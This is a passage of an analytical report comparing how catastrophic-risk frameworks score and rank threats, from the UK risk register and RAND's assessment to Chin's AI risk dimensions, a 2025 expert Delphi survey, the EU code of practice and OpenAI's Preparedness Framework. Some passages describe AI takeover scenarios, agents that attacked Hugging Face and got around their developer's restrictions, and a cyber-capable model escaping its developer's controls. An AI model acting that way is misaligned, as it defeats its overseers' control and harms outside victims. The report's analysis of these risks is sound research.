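Its scales are also better than those of many matrices. Each band for likelihood or deaths is about five times the one below it, so both scales are roughly logarithmic, and adding the two scores is a rough way of multiplying the chance by the number of deaths. If the sums for two risks differ by 2 or more, the one with the higher sum has more expected deaths. Risks A and B have sums of 7 and 8, which are too close for this rule to rank them. The rule fails in the open-ended bands at the edges of the grid, where the pandemic is. It also applies only to deaths, and officials combine deaths with six other kinds of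 impact before plotting a risk.

### A tool for planning

Officials could reply that Cox's test is the wrong one, because nobody has to choose between risks A and B. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* describes the register as a planning tool that doesn't predict events. The UK government (2008) also warned that the chart in the first edition showed only roughly where groups of risks stood relative to one another.

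The older methodology shows how planners were supposed to use the matrix. Risks in the red cells probably need their own plans. For most of the others, officials can prepare for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power. A hospital needs a working generator whether a storm or a hacker caused the power cut, so it matters little which of the two ranks higher. For this purpose, putting a risk in a neighbouring cell by mistake does harm only if it moves the risk across the boundary between red and amber.

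The 2025 edition also shows the government's uncertainty. Each risk has its own small matrix, with lines extending from the point to show how far the true values might be from it. The lines for risks A and B would almost certainly overlap, so a careful reader would see that their order was in doubt. The large matrix, which most people will look at, doesn't have these lines.

I'd accept this defence for the choice between a specific plan and a general one, but the government claims more than that.

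According to the 2026 guide, the shared scales let businesses and emergency planners "compare different threats accurately and prioritise their actions". The guide also lists the most significant risks based on likelihood and impact. Readers who use the matrix to set priorities are following the government's advice, and Cox's objections fully apply to them.

Priority lists can go wrong even if the scores are perfect. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, considered an agency that works down a ranked list of safeguards until its money runs out. If the benefits of the safeguards are uncertain and correlated, the agency may not get the best set for its budget. For example, a second flood wall on the same river may rank highly even if it would add little once the first is built, because the ranking scores each project separately.

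### Six threats on an American list

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the US Congress directed the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to assess threats that could set back human civilisation or cause extinction. RAND, an American research organisation, carried out the assessment and published it in 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. Henry Willis, who had worked with Lundberg on an earlier comparison of ten homeland-security hazards, led the team. The report covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, severe climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

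Some of these might not qualify for the British register, because its older methodology generally required a chance of at least 1 in 100,000 in the next year. Asteroids a kilometre or more across hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years, so officials would normally leave them out, however many people one might kill. The rule keeps the register useful to emergency planners, who can do little about such an asteroid. The same rule would make no sense in an assessment of threats to civilisation, because the rarest events may also be the worst.

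For every threat, Congress asked how likely it is, what the consequences would be, what drives the risk, how uncertain the estimates are, and whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten years. The Act calls for separate estimates of likelihood and consequences where they are feasible and credible, which allows for threats that nobody can quantify.

Asteroids and supervolcanoes are the easiest to quantify. Scientists can estimate roughly how often large impacts and eruptions happen from craters, ash deposits and telescope surveys, so RAND could give their likelihood as a frequency. Past pandemics also allow rough estimates, although they reveal little about engineered pathogens. Climate change is a continuing process, so scientists project how far it will go instead of counting how often it happens. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, too few to calculate a frequency.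 There is no record of AI catastrophes, so RAND described the risk in words. An analyst could fill the gap with experts' likelihood ratings, but putting those in the same column as frequencies from the geological record would make the estimates look more uniform than they are.

RAND expected overall global catastrophic risk to increase over the coming decade, mainly because of threats that human activity creates or worsens. Supervolcanoes and asteroids contribute little to the increase because their natural frequency will stay about the same. They also have the best numerical estimates, so ranking the six threats on numerical estimates alone would give a solid comparison of eruptions with impacts but leave out most of the reason for concern.

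The descriptions also go out of date at different rates. The Act calls for a new report every ten years, which is often enough for supervolcanoes but not for AI. RAND described AI in 2024, before agents had coordinated an attack that nobody ordered, and a reader in 2033 would learn very little from that description about the systems of the time.

### One event under two headings

RAND treats AI largely as something that makes other dangers worse. For example, it could help someone design a pathogen, or it could pressure leaders into deciding too quickly about nuclear weapons. This approach is sensible, but it makes AI a different kind of entry from the other five, such as asteroids, which can each directly cause mass death. In many of the AI scenarios, people would die from a disease or a nuclear explosion, both of which are already listed separately.

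Suppose a group uses an AI system to design a virus that causes a pandemic. An analyst could count this event under pandemics, AI or both. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of such an event over ten years is 1 per cent, the chance of a pandemic without AI's help is 3 per cent, and the chance of an AI catastrophe that involves no pathogen is 1 per cent. If we assume for simplicity that at most one of these happens, the true chance of a catastrophe is 5 per cent.

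| Where the AI-assisted pandemic goes | Pandemics | AI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both headings | 4% | 2% | 6% |
| Pandemics only | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| AI only | 3% | 2% | 5% |

The first row includes the event twice, so its total is too high. The other two rows have the correct total, but an AI catastrophe is a quarter as likely as a pandemic in one and two-thirds as likely in the other, even though all three rows describe the same world. If AI companies and vaccine researchers were competing for the same safety budget, each side could choose the row that suited it without misstating any probability.

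Counting each event once gives a correct total, but it doesn't show how much of the risk is "due to" AI. In this example, the AI-assisted pandemic needs both the AI system and the biological materials, so removing either would prevent it. Removing AI would reduce the total risk by 2 percentage points, and removing dangerous biology would reduce it by 4. Both figures are correct, but they add up to more than the 5 per cent total because each includes the AI-assisted pandemic.

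Double counting can also distort spending. Suppose that DNA order screening and safeguards inside AI models would each stop 60 per cent of AI-assisted pandemics. An official who keeps separate budgets for biology and AI might credit them with preventing 120 per cent of these pandemics. If the two programmes work independently, both fail in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of cases, so together they stop 84 per cent. Whichever programme comes second adds only 24 percentage points, and the official should compare its cost with that figure instead of 60.

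British officials have partly addressed this problem. Under the older methodology, they scored only single events and listed connections between them separately. Risks are "linked" if they share a cause or one causes the other, as when a storm leads to a flood. They are "compound" if they have no common cause but one makes the other more harmful, as when heavy snow falls during a fuel shortage. The government treats AI as an influence on acute risks, so it does not count an AI-assisted cyber attack once as AI and again as a cyber attack. However, this leaves no entry for a disaster caused directly by an AI system with no other hazard involved.

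An analyst could keep both kinds of information by giving AI a row of multipliers instead of a single score. In the invented example, AI raises the chance of a pandemic from 3 to 4 per cent, a multiplier of about 1.33. Nuclear war and cyber attacks would have their own multipliers, and the 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe without a pathogen would get a separate entry. A multiplier could be below 1 if, for example, AI helped scientists produce vaccines fast enough to stop outbreaks from becoming pandemics. Nobody yet has good estimates of these multipliers, but researchers could study them one at a time, much as Hong and colleagues did in comparing novices in a laboratory with and without AI.

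## AI risks classified by dimension and rated by experts

RAND's assessment lists whole threats, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Analysts can also break a catastrophe into parts and look for parts that different catastrophes share. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) uses three parts: a critical system fails, some mechanism spreads the failure around the world, and people fail to prevent or limit it. In its asteroid example, crops lose the sunlight they need, dust from the impact spreads worldwide and blocks that light, and nobody has the technology to deflect the asteroid.

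In this classification, a system is critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Critical systems range from physical conditions, cells and human anatomy to ecosystems and technology, such as utilities and health services. A failure can spread through nature, as dust does through the air, or through networks that people built, such as air travel. It can also spread by copying, as viruses, computer worms and ideas do. Prevention may fail at the level of individuals, institutions or the international system.

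These categories form a nominal scale, meaning they have names but no order and can't be added up. The scheme therefore can't rank catastrophes, and Avin and colleagues don't try to rank them. According to the 2024 reprint, the scheme became the framework for much of the later research at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

### A pandemic and a cyber attack in three parts

Avin and colleagues analyze a pandemic scenario that begins with an accidental release from a laboratory. None of the eight scenarios in their table is a plain cyber attack, but they describe how one would spread. They don't name the failures that would allow it, so the last cell of this report's table uses the Slammer worm.

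| Part | Pandemic from a laboratory | Cyber attack |
|---|---|---|
| Critical system | Human anatomy, among others | Health and security systems, mines, power plants |
| Spread | A biological replicator, transport networks, air and water | Digital networks, faster with a worm |
| Failure of prevention | Lack of skill, bad incentives, too few staff, weak international monitoring | For Slammer, administrators who hadn't installed the patch |

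Pathogens and cyber attacks can both spread by copying themselves through networks that people built. Cutting links in the network slows both, which is why health authorities restrict travel and network operators block a worm's traffic. The critical systems they threaten have less in common. A generator and paper records can keep a hospital working through a cyber attack, but they won't protect its staff from infection.

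The scheme is therefore better suited to finding shared safeguards than to comparing severity. Asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nuclear war can all block sunlight, so a way to produce food without photosynthesis would help after any of them. Avin and colleagues caution that a safeguard's priority also depends on its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each threat, not only on how many threats it addresses.

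The tables omit failures of prevention because including them would split every scenario into many smaller ones. A natural pandemic is one entry, for example, but poor surveillance of animal diseases and a careless laboratory call for different remedies. An official in charge of prevention needs this detail. AI also has only one entry, for its use as a weapon, so the tables don't cover a system that escapes its developer's control.

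### Chin's seven dimensions

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides AI risks more finely, into six: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks; cyber offence; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental harm; and geopolitical conflict. Chin chose the first three because leading AI companies typically test their models for related capabilities. Sudden loss of control means that an AI system rapidly becomes far more intelligent than people and takes over.

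Chin gives every risk a code on seven dimensions. He writes "variable" where a dimension isn't central to the risk.

| Dimension | Meaning | CBRN | Cyber offence | Sudden loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Misuse or accident | Intentional | Intentional | Variable |
| Competency | Harm from what a model can do, or from its failures | Competent | Competent | Competent |
| Entity | Whether humans, AI or both cause the harm | Humans | Variable | AI |
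| Polarity | Harm from one agent, or from interactions among several | Single-agent | Single-agent | Single-agent |
| Linearity | A direct chain of causes, or feedback and cascading failures | Linear | Linear | Linear |
| Reach | Harm mostly to those involved in the activity, or to outsiders | Internalised | Internalised | Internalised |
| Order | A direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect | First-order | First-order | First-order |

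The last dimension is whether a harm is a first-order or second-order effect. If AI puts huge numbers of people out of work, the unemployment is first-order, and political unrest among the unemployed is second-order.

CBRN and cyber offence differ on only one of the seven dimensions, and only slightly. Chin codes the entity as "humans" for CBRN and "variable" for cyber offence, since AI agents could in theory carry out a whole cyber attack without human involvement. But "variable" can include humans. If it counts as a match for any other code, cyber offence matches both CBRN and sudden loss of control on all seven dimensions.

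This similarity is useful to an AI developer. Chin links safeguards to the codes, and those for intentional harm include checking who the customers are, detecting misuse and protecting the model from theft. A developer should use these safeguards against both bioweapons and cyber attacks, because both involve someone misusing a capable model.

Chin's dimensions omit several things that a health ministry or a power company needs to know: whether the attacker has to obtain physical materials, whether one victim can infect the next, how soon anyone will notice the attack, and how quickly defenders can fix the weakness it exploits. CBRN and cyber attacks often differ on these points. Chin's discussion mentions that cyber attacks can take place entirely in the digital domain and that their harm depends on the target, but neither point changes how the risks are coded.

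### Codes that another person might change

Chin coded the risks alone, and some of his choices seem inconsistent with his definitions. He defines internalised harm as harm that falls mostly on people or organisations directly involved in the activity. He codes CBRN as internalised, even though the victims of a biological attack usually have no connection to the AI model or the attacker. He also codes sudden loss of control as internalised, although his example ends in human extinction. He may want to reserve "externalised" for side effects such as pollution, but his definition doesn't include that restriction. I would expect a second coder who had only the definition to choose "externalised" for all three risks in the table.

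Chin also codes gradual loss of control inconsistently. In this scenario, many AI systems slowly take over work and decisions until people lose their autonomy. He codes it as variable on competency and order in his discussion, but as "competent" and "first-order" in his summary table.

Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective. A simple test of the codes would be to have several people code the six risks using the definitions, and count how often they agree. Experience with CVSS suggests that written definitions won't guarantee agreement.

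The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, ten months after the paper, is a good test case. Nobody ordered the attack, hundreds of AI agents took part, and the victim was an outside company. The natural codes are unintentional, competent, AI, multi-agent and externalised. Cyber offence is the closest of Chin's risks in subject, but three of those five codes differ from his entry for it. Sudden loss of control fits better on intent and entity, but not on polarity or reach. Describing the incident by dimension keeps some information that an analyst would lose by filing it under one of the six headings, which is an advantage even if some of Chin's own codes need correcting.

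### From a design tool to an epidemic

Chin also describes how each risk could unfold, from hazard to event to consequences. In his biological example, the hazard is a biological design tool, an AI model that helps scientists design biological molecules or organisms. A developer builds the tool and makes it available. A malicious user then uses it to design a harmful agent, produces and releases the agent, and people fall ill.

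In the biological pathway, limits on the tool's capabilities come before the design step, DNA screening comes between design and production, and vaccines come after the release. The pathway for cyber offence has no comparable production step, since the attacker can go from the model to the attack without making anything physical. This difference matters to defenders, but the seven codes don't capture it.

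A pathway can also show how much AI adds to a risk. Chin doesn't estimate any probabilities, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of designing a working agent, a 10 per cent chance of then producing it and a 50 per cent chance of then releasing it effectively. The chance that all three steps succeed is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.5 per cent. An AI tool that guaranteed a working design would double this to 5 per cent, and further help with design couldn't raise it any more. If AI also doubled the chance of producing the agent, the total would reach 10 per cent. Laboratory trials like that of Hong and colleagues are informative because the risk AI adds depends on which steps it helps with.

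The pathway for sudden loss of control is much less detailed. The hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is that it makes bioweapons and drones, and the consequence is human extinction. Chin takes the scenario from a work of fiction and explains that people who worry about this risk rarely spell out the physical steps. They argue instead that catastrophe is the default outcome once such a system exists. He therefore places most safeguards before that point, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated AI research. But some defences from the biological pathway would also apply, since the event includes a biological attack.

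Chin pairs each risk with a historical event. For CBRN he uses the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others. For cyber offence he uses Stuxnet, a worm that reportedly destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. For sudden loss of control he uses the 1973 military coup in Chile, in which a powerful group with its own aims plotted in secret and then took over quickly. These events make the mechanisms easier to picture, but not the scale. None came close to Chin's threshold for a catastrophe, which is on the order of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order.

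### A survey of 272 experts

Chin leaves out likelihood and severity, the two things that Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts to estimate in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Chin and Manheim are among the study's 188 authors, many of whom took part as experts.

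The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three. The experts considered 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The 24 range from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals.

For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. By setting these thresholds for the same level, the researchers implicitly treated a million deaths as equivalent to $100 billion in losses.

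The experts rated the risks under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short to avoid steering the answers, and they accept that the experts may have imagined different policies.

Under business as usual, the average estimate for a catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. The five with the highest average severity were:

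| Risk | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Average chance of catastrophe | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

With pragmatic mitigations, experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell to 12 per cent for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, and to 7 per cent for competitive dynamics (reckless racing between developers or states). Five risks stayed above 10 per cent, and all 24 stayed above 5 per cent.

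The order within the table means little, because three risks tie at 3.49 and the intervals for the chance of catastrophe overlap heavily. The average severity also treats the steps between the five levels as equal, although "substantial" covers 1 to 99 deaths and "severe" covers up to a million. A risk certain to be severe would score 4, as would one with an even chance of being substantial or catastrophic.

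Adding the percentages would not give an overall chance of catastrophe, because the categories overlap and one disaster could belong to several. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon fits both the dangerous capabilities category and the weapons and cyberattacks category.

That second category also puts malware together with autonomous, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The 21 per cent figure therefore can't show whether the experts fear AI-assisted pathogens more than AI-assisted cyber attacks. The researchers chose broad categories because finer ones would have made an already long survey longer.

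### What the averages hide

The intervals in the table concern the panel's average, and individual answers varied far more. About 120 experts rated dangerous capabilities. An average based on 120 answers has an interval of about 4.75 points on either side only if the answers have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of about 27 points:

4.75 ÷ 1.96 × √120 ≈ 27

The spread of the answers is larger than their average of 21.5 per cent. Since nobody can answer below zero, some experts must have given very high numbers while many others gave low ones. For example, if four-fifths of the panel had said 8 per cent and one-fifth had said 75 per cent, the average and spread would roughly match the survey's, yet no expert would have given a figure near the average. Saeri and colleagues confirm that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

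Some of this disagreement may come from how experts read the question. A loss of $100 billion over five years is $20 billion a year, and one expert wrote that AI-assisted scams already cost more than that. If many small losses are added up, a catastrophe from fraud is almost certain, but an expert who pictured a single huge disaster would give a far lower probability. Another expert pointed out that losses would also reach $100 billion if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, even in a future that was good for society as a whole.

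Press coverage can make the definition of catastrophe sound narrower than it is. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened with a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". The article mentions further down that financial or intangible harm can also qualify. Under those criteria, an expert could have given a high probability of catastrophe while expecting no deaths.

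The experts also disagreed about which risks worried them most. When Saeri and colleagues asked all of them to choose three of the 24 risks, only 26.8 per cent chose the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks. If the experts had chosen at random, about 12.5 per cent would have picked each risk. The ranking by concern also differs from the ranking by severity. For example, overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by severity.

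### Who answered

The panel came from 37 countries, but 79 per cent of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America, and 68 per cent of the panel were men. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risks are probably more worried about them than people who ignore it. The experts also rated only the risks in their own fields, so each estimate may come from the people most inclined to take that risk seriously.

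Expertise in a risk is different from skill in forecasting. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a record of accuracy did. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, but they used thresholds as high as 800 million deaths, so their estimates aren't comparable with the experts'. A fair comparison would need both groups to use the same definition of catastrophe.

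The answers are also almost a year old. The panel finished before AI agents attacked Hugging Face and before the stronger models of 2026 appeared. Asking the same experts again would show how much those events changed their minds.

### Reasons behind the ratings

In their written comments, the experts raised many of the attributes that other frameworks use, including ease of proliferation and reversibility. One expert argued that nobody will be able to contain dangerous capabilities once they spread. Another compared AI-driven cyber attacks to earthquakes, because societies may be unable to prevent them but can learn to rebuild afterwards. But nobody scored the risks on these attributes, so the study can't show how much each one contributed to a rating.

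This makes the ratings hard to update. If freely downloadable models caught up with the best closed ones, the chance of an AI-assisted attack would presumably rise, but a reader can't tell from the 21 per cent figure by how much. Lundberg and Willis's rankings are easier to update because a reader can check which facts in their hazard profiles have changed.

Chin's codes have the opposite weakness. Readers can see why he coded CBRN as intentional and can challenge that choice, but even a perfect set of codes wouldn't show whether CBRN is more likely or more deadly than cyber offence. The Delphi ratings cover both likelihood and severity. They are good evidence that many people who work on AI risk think a catastrophe by 2030 is a serious possibility, but much weaker evidence that its true probability is close to 20 per cent.

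Researchers could combine the two methods by asking a panel to rate each risk and code its attributes. They could then measure how well the panelists agree on the codes and look for attributes that go with high ratings. But with only 24 risks and seven or more attributes, several explanations would probably fit the ratings equally well. Splitting broad categories such as weapons and cyberattacks would provide more cases and allow a direct comparison of pathogens with malware.

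## Criteria in the EU code of practice and OpenAI's framework

The European Union and OpenAI use lists of attributes to decide which dangers an AI developer must test for and guard against. These lists have more immediate consequences than Chin's codes or the Delphi panel's ratings, which don't require anyone to act.

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on them. To give companies more concrete guidance, the European Commission appointed independent experts to draft a code of practice. Companies can sign it voluntarily as one way to show that they comply with the Act. The part on catastrophic dangers, the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), applies only to providers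 of models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

### Six attributes and four required risks

The EU code of practice turns the AI Act's definition of systemic risk into conditions that every systemic risk must meet, and adds six attributes that help to make a risk systemic.

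| Attribute | A risk counts as more systemic if |
|---|---|
| Capability | it grows with the model's abilities, or appears only in the most capable models |
| Reach | it grows as the model's reach grows |
| Speed | the harm can arrive faster than anyone can respond |
| Cascading | it can set off other systemic risks or a chain reaction |
| Irreversibility | undoing the harm would take extraordinary effort or be impossible |
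| Asymmetry | a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm |

A company lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, considers these attributes, and decides which risks are systemic. It doesn't score the risks, and the code sets no minimum number of attributes that must apply. Two companies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same risk, and it would be hard to prove either wrong.

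However, the code requires every signatory to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. A signatory can't drop one of these by arguing that it is slow or easy to reverse. The attributes only affect which other risks it must assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of how it follows the code, gives election interference and influence operations as examples of manipulation.

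### What changed between the drafts

The first draft, from November 2024, had a longer list of eight attributes: the risk's origin, the actors behind it, their intent, its novelty, the ratio of its probability to its severity, its speed, its visibility as it develops, and how events unfold, for example linearly or in a cascade. Only speed and cascading are recognisable in the final list.

Several of the discarded attributes resemble Chin's dimensions. They describe a risk without indicating how serious it is. For example, a deliberate attack isn't automatically more systemic than an accident. All six attributes in the final list indicate a more serious risk, so they are more useful for deciding what belongs on a list of serious risks. They are less useful for choosing a safeguard, because they no longer separate deliberate misuse from accidents.

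The code still covers probability, since signatories estimate how likely and how severe each systemic risk is after identifying it. It has no obvious replacement for visibility. Suppose thousands of employers use the same AI model to sort job applications, and it rejects qualified people from one ethnic group. The harm would build up slowly, and most victims would never learn why they were turned down. It would score low on speed, even though it is serious partly because it is hard to see.

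The list of required risks also became shorter. The first draft named six, including large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed discrimination only as a risk for companies to consider. It contained 16 commitments that applied only to providers of models with systemic risk. Critics objected that the drafters favoured speculative dangers, above all loss of control, over harms with much better evidence. The drafters based their choice on the Act's definition and on the risks that international work on AI safety had singled out.

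The definition partly justifies leaving discrimination off the list. Fairly simple software can discriminate against job applicants, so the harm isn't obviously specific to the most capable models, and the Act has separate rules for AI used in hiring. But the Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination in discussing systemic risks, so the drafters could have kept discrimination on the list. The critics' description of loss of control as speculative was fairer in 2025 than it is now. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got around their developer's restrictions, though the claim that such an incident could lead to a catastrophe is still supported mostly by argument.

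### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which abilities of its models the company watches most closely. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI makes an ability a "Tracked Category" if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can identify a chain of causes that leads from the AI ability to severe harm.
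2. Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could reach the level in the definition.
4. Net new: the same outcome wasn't possible at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker with the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can repair it.

Three categories passed: biological and chemical weapons, cyber security, and AI self-improvement, which means AI that speeds up the development of better AI.

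A risk must meet all five of OpenAI's criteria to be tracked, whereas the EU's six attributes are considerations to weigh. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a lower "Research Category" partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. This was a reasonable decision about testing, since a company can't run a test that it isn't allowed to design. However, it doesn't mean that nuclear weapons are less dangerous than computer attacks, because the tracked categories aren't a list of the worst possible dangers.

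OpenAI excluded persuasion from its tracked risks for different reasons, judging that it didn't fit the definition of severe harm and that many of its problems need society-wide solutions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on LessWrong, accepted that such solutions are needed but denied that this excused OpenAI from tracking the risk.

| Danger | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | EU code |
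|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Required |
| Cyber attacks | Tracked | Required |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Required, as part of CBRN |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Outside the framework | Required |

OpenAI therefore uses two lists of risks for the same models. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, covers all four risks the EU requires, including manipulation, which the legal requirement put back on the company's list. But the framework sets no levels for manipulation and provides no way to measure it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring for influence operations after release to testing models for the ability beforehand.

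The April 2025 criteria still appear to be in force. OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, but included no new text. Two weeks later, it applied the old cyber thresholds word for word to its new model, GPT-6 Astra, and linked the framework's name to its announcement of the 2025 version.

### Biology and cyber offence under both lists

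Neither list comes with values for particular risks. The entries in this table are judgements, and another analyst could reasonably change some of them.

| Criterion | Biological weapon | Cyber attack |
|---|---|---|
| *EU code* | | |
| Capability | Applies | Applies |
| Reach | One determined user may be enough | Grows as more people and agents use the model |
| Speed | Days to months | Seconds to weeks |
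| Cascading | Through illness, then absent workers and closed borders | Through networks, then the services that depend on them |
| Irreversibility | High for a contagious agent | Varies; defenders can often repair systems |
| Asymmetry | Applies | Applies |
| *OpenAI* | | |
| Plausible | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Partly, through tests of knowledge and laboratory skills | Largely, by letting the model attack real software |
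| Severe | Yes | Yes, but only for attacks far worse than any so far |
| Net new | Novices could make known agents | Small groups could attack on a much larger scale |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Mainly irremediable | Mainly instantaneous |

The last row shows the clearest difference. OpenAI's fifth criterion requires a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, and biology and cyber offence meet it for nearly opposite reasons. A contagious pathogen acts slowly, since people take days to fall ill and an epidemic takes weeks or months to grow, but nobody can recall it once it is circulating. A cyber attack meets the criterion because its harm is immediate. It can shut down a power grid in minutes, though engineers can usually restart the grid, rebuild the computers and fix the vulnerability.

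The EU code treats speed and irreversibility as separate criteria, so a company that follows it can record whether a fast-moving harm is also irreversible. This matters for safeguards because, where defenders can repair the damage, spending on backups and recovery may do as much good as spending on prevention. Spending on recovery helps much less if a single release can start a pandemic.

Reversibility varies within both domains, though. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, and doctors can treat exposed people with antibiotics, so an anthrax attack is far easier to contain than a contagious one. Some cyber attacks do permanent damage. Nobody can take back a stolen copy of an AI model, and deaths caused by a hospital computer failure are permanent. An analyst has to decide whether "irreversible" refers to the harm already done or to being unable to stop more of it. Biology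 and cyber offence differ mainly in how easily people can stop further harm.

Pathogens and cyber attacks also differ in severity. Pandemics have exceeded OpenAI's threshold many times over. NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage, at most a tenth of what the framework requires, and no known cyber attack has killed thousands of people. Cyber offence therefore meets this criterion because of plausible scenarios, such as attacks on many hospitals or power grids at once, but the historical evidence for these is weaker than for pandemics.

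Cyber capabilities are easier to measure than biological ones. OpenAI can test whether a model can break into a real browser, but it can't test whether a model can start an epidemic. According to the 2025 framework, its biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the release, and include questions such as how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. Such tests may overstate how much a model helps in practice. In Hong and colleagues' trial, models that excelled on written questions gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory. The criteria thus admit biological risks, which have strong evidence of large-scale harm but only indirect tests, as well as cyber risks, which can be tested directly but have less evidence of harm on that scale.

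### What "High" and "Critical" measure

OpenAI gives each tracked category two thresholds. A "zero-day" in the cyber column is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

| Level | Biology and chemistry | Cyber security |
|---|---|---|
| High | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
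| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering or production cycle without human help | Finds and exploits zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

In both columns, High means that a model significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical means that it opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. These definitions concern novelty, and a new route isn't necessarily deadlier than an existing one.

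A High model in biology could be more dangerous than a Critical model in cyber security. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the High model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 50,000 people by one percentage point, which adds 500 expected deaths a year. If the Critical model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 2,000 people by five points, it adds 100. Other numbers would reverse the result, and readers can't tell from the threshold texts which are more realistic, because the texts contain no probabilities.

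OpenAI's descriptions of the harm don't match across domains either. For Critical biology, it writes that a new agent comparable to the worst known ones could cause millions of deaths, with few safeguards available to society. For Critical cyber security, it refers to a possible "catastrophe" from attacks on military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure, but gives no number. The two share only the framework's minimum of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Millions of deaths are roughly a thousand times that minimum, so two models rated Critical could differ greatly in the harm they might cause.

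In the Frontier Governance Framework, Tier 2 and Tier 3 for biology and cyber offence repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. Yet its definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the minimum in the Preparedness Framework. The two frameworks can pair nearly identical thresholds with such different amounts of harm because the thresholds describe what a model can do rather than the harm that could result.

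The levels are more comparable in what they require OpenAI's staff to do. In both domains, High requires strong security and protection against misuse before release, and Critical requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. For cyber security, however, High also requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use, because a model that is good at breaking into computers might escape OpenAI's own controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another online commentary, notes that no other category triggers those safeguards, and therefore expresses concern about where OpenAI set the cyber thresholds.

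### Astra at the Critical level

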